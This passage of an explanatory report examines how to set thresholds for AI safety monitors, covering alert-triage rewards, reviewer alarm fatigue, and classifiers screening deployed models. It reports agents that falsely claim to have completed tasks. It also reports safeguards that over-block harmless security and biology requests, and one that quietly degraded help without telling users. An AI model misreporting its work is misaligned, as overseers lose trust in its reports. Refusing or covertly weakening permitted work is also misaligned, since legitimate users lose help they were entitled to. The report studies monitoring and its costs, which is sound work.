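Training can also make a second stage weigh missed attacks against false alarms in the wrong ratio. Canale gave a small model 1 point for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, half a point for passing an attack on to an analyst, and nothing for passing on a false alarm. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p points on average and passing it on earns p/2. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 40%. By the cost rule, a 40% threshold means that a missed attack counts as only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

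Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. Afterwards, it wrongly closed 43% to 86% of them, depending on the training run. Canale considers the rewards a likely cause but could not confirm this, and a larger penalty for closing attacks had mixed results.

### People as the last stage

Human reviewers are often the last stage of a cascade, and they can review only a limited number of cases. In the million-run example, raising the FPR from 0.1% to 1% increases the number of failures flagged each day from 46 to 75, but it also increases the number of alarms from about 1,000 to about 10,000. If reviewers can still read only 1,000 alarms and pick them at random, they will find about seven failures instead of 46. Reading the highest-scoring alarms first avoids this loss, but the extra alarms then go unread.

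Reviewers who could read all 10,000 might still pay less attention to each, because people tend to ignore alarms after too many false ones (alarm fatigue). If the larger workload cuts the share of real failures they recognise by more than about 38%, they will find fewer failures at the lower threshold than at the higher one.

Axelsson expected security officers to react this way to false intrusion alerts but didn't test it. Canale treats analysts' attention as the scarcest resource in intrusion detection and judges detectors by what they find while raising at most ten false alarms a day, but doesn't measure how attention changes. Alarm fatigue may explain why the testers in Anthropic's coding study missed most of the dangerous commands, but so could haste or lack of skill. An operator can measure reviewers' recall the same way, by mixing known failures into their work.

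When the number of reviews is fixed, the useful measure is how many failures they find. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that say they have completed a task when the database shows that they haven't. The agents handled simulated airline, retail and telecom requests. Advani trained a simple classifier on the words in their runs and had it choose which runs a person should check. Applied to 1,000 runs with about 70 false claims, its results work out as follows:

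| Runs reviewed | False claims found | Precision | Extra reviews per extra claim found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 72% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 3.4 |
| 200 | 62 | 31% | 8.4 |

Advani compared the classifier with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge. With 10% of runs reviewed, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the judge found 13%. But the published precision and recall imply that about 7% of the classifier's test cases were false claims, compared with about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of cases are false claims, even a perfect judge can find only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of cases. The classifier's advantage is therefore much smaller than the raw percentages suggest.

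The classifier still seems to rank runs better, with an AUROC of 0.834 against about 0.64 for the judge. Averaging their scores, with three quarters of the weight on the classifier, raised the AUROC to 0.855. But the classifier depends on the vocabulary of each business. When Advani trained it on airline requests and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC averaged about 0.67.

### Milder responses and lower thresholds

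An alarm doesn't have to block anything. The system can record the run for later review, ask the user to confirm, delay the action until someone has checked it, or send the request to a less capable model. By the cost rule, a response that costs c on a harmless run and prevents an amount of harm b on a failure is worth using when

p > c / (c + b)

A milder response permits a lower threshold if it reduces c by a larger factor than it reduces b.

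Suppose that in the million-run example, a failure does 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a harmless run. If the operator can only block, the best threshold is 2.27. Suppose the operator can also reroute a request to a weaker model, and that rerouting does a tenth as much harm to a harmless user as blocking and prevents 90% of the harm from a failure. The best policy is then to reroute above a score of about 1.54 and block above 3.0.

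| Policy | Failures blocked | Failures rerouted | Harmless runs blocked | Harmless runs rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block only | 77 | 0 | 11,700 | 0 |
| Block or reroute | 50 | 43 | 1,350 | 61,000 |

The second policy acts on 93 failures instead of 77 and blocks far fewer harmless runs. It cuts the total cost by nearly half, even counting the harm that rerouting doesn't prevent.

Each mild response fails in some situations. Logging can't stop a single irreversible action. Asking for confirmation is useless if the user is the attacker, and it may add little protection if users approve prompts as readily as Anthropic's testers did. Delays use up reviewers' time, and an urgent task may not be able to wait. Rerouting helps only to the extent that the second model is less able to do harm, and a less capable model is often less useful to legitimate users.

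### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used rerouting when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Separate classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier fired, the system notified the user and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this was a far better experience than a refusal. It had tuned the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model quickly, and called them "stricter than would be ideal".

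According to Anthropic, the classifiers fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests Anthropic meant to catch, so it is not a false-positive rate. At launch, Anthropic deliberately rerouted most questions about biology and chemistry. The figure is also a share of sessions, while the earlier system's 0.05% is a share of queries.

Some users can have very high fallback rates even when the average is 5%. If 4% of sessions were about biology or security and 90% of those fell back to the older model, while only 1% of other sessions did, the overall rate would still be below 5%. SC Media reported a complaint from Valentina Palmiotti, a head of security research at IBM, that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to security, including reading a blog post. The Italian technology site ilSoftware.it reported that, according to the immunologist Derya Unutmaz,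 ordinary cancer terminology set off the safeguards. These complaints don't show how common the problem was, but *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* gives fallback rates that varied widely between tests and reached 100% on one called ProgramBench.

When one safeguard detected work on developing advanced language models, Fable 5 gave less effective help without notifying the user. After protests, Anthropic apologised and made this safeguard visible too, as Fortune (2026) reported. A hidden response may be harder for attackers to work around, but harmless users can't report a false alarm they don't know about, or tell whether a poor answer comes from the model or the monitor.

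Anthropic later suspended access to Fable 5, then restored it with a new cybersecurity classifier. It acknowledged that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin", to miss fewer dangerous ones. It said it had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which amounts to setting a lower threshold.

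In August 2026, Anthropic also updated the biology classifier by rewriting the rules that define which requests are harmful, consulting experts and retraining it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. After the update, questions about lab results or symptoms set off the classifier much less often, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5.

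Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless questions from risky ones and still generally catches the requests it should. But the company published no miss rates for the old and new versions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from a narrower safety margin.
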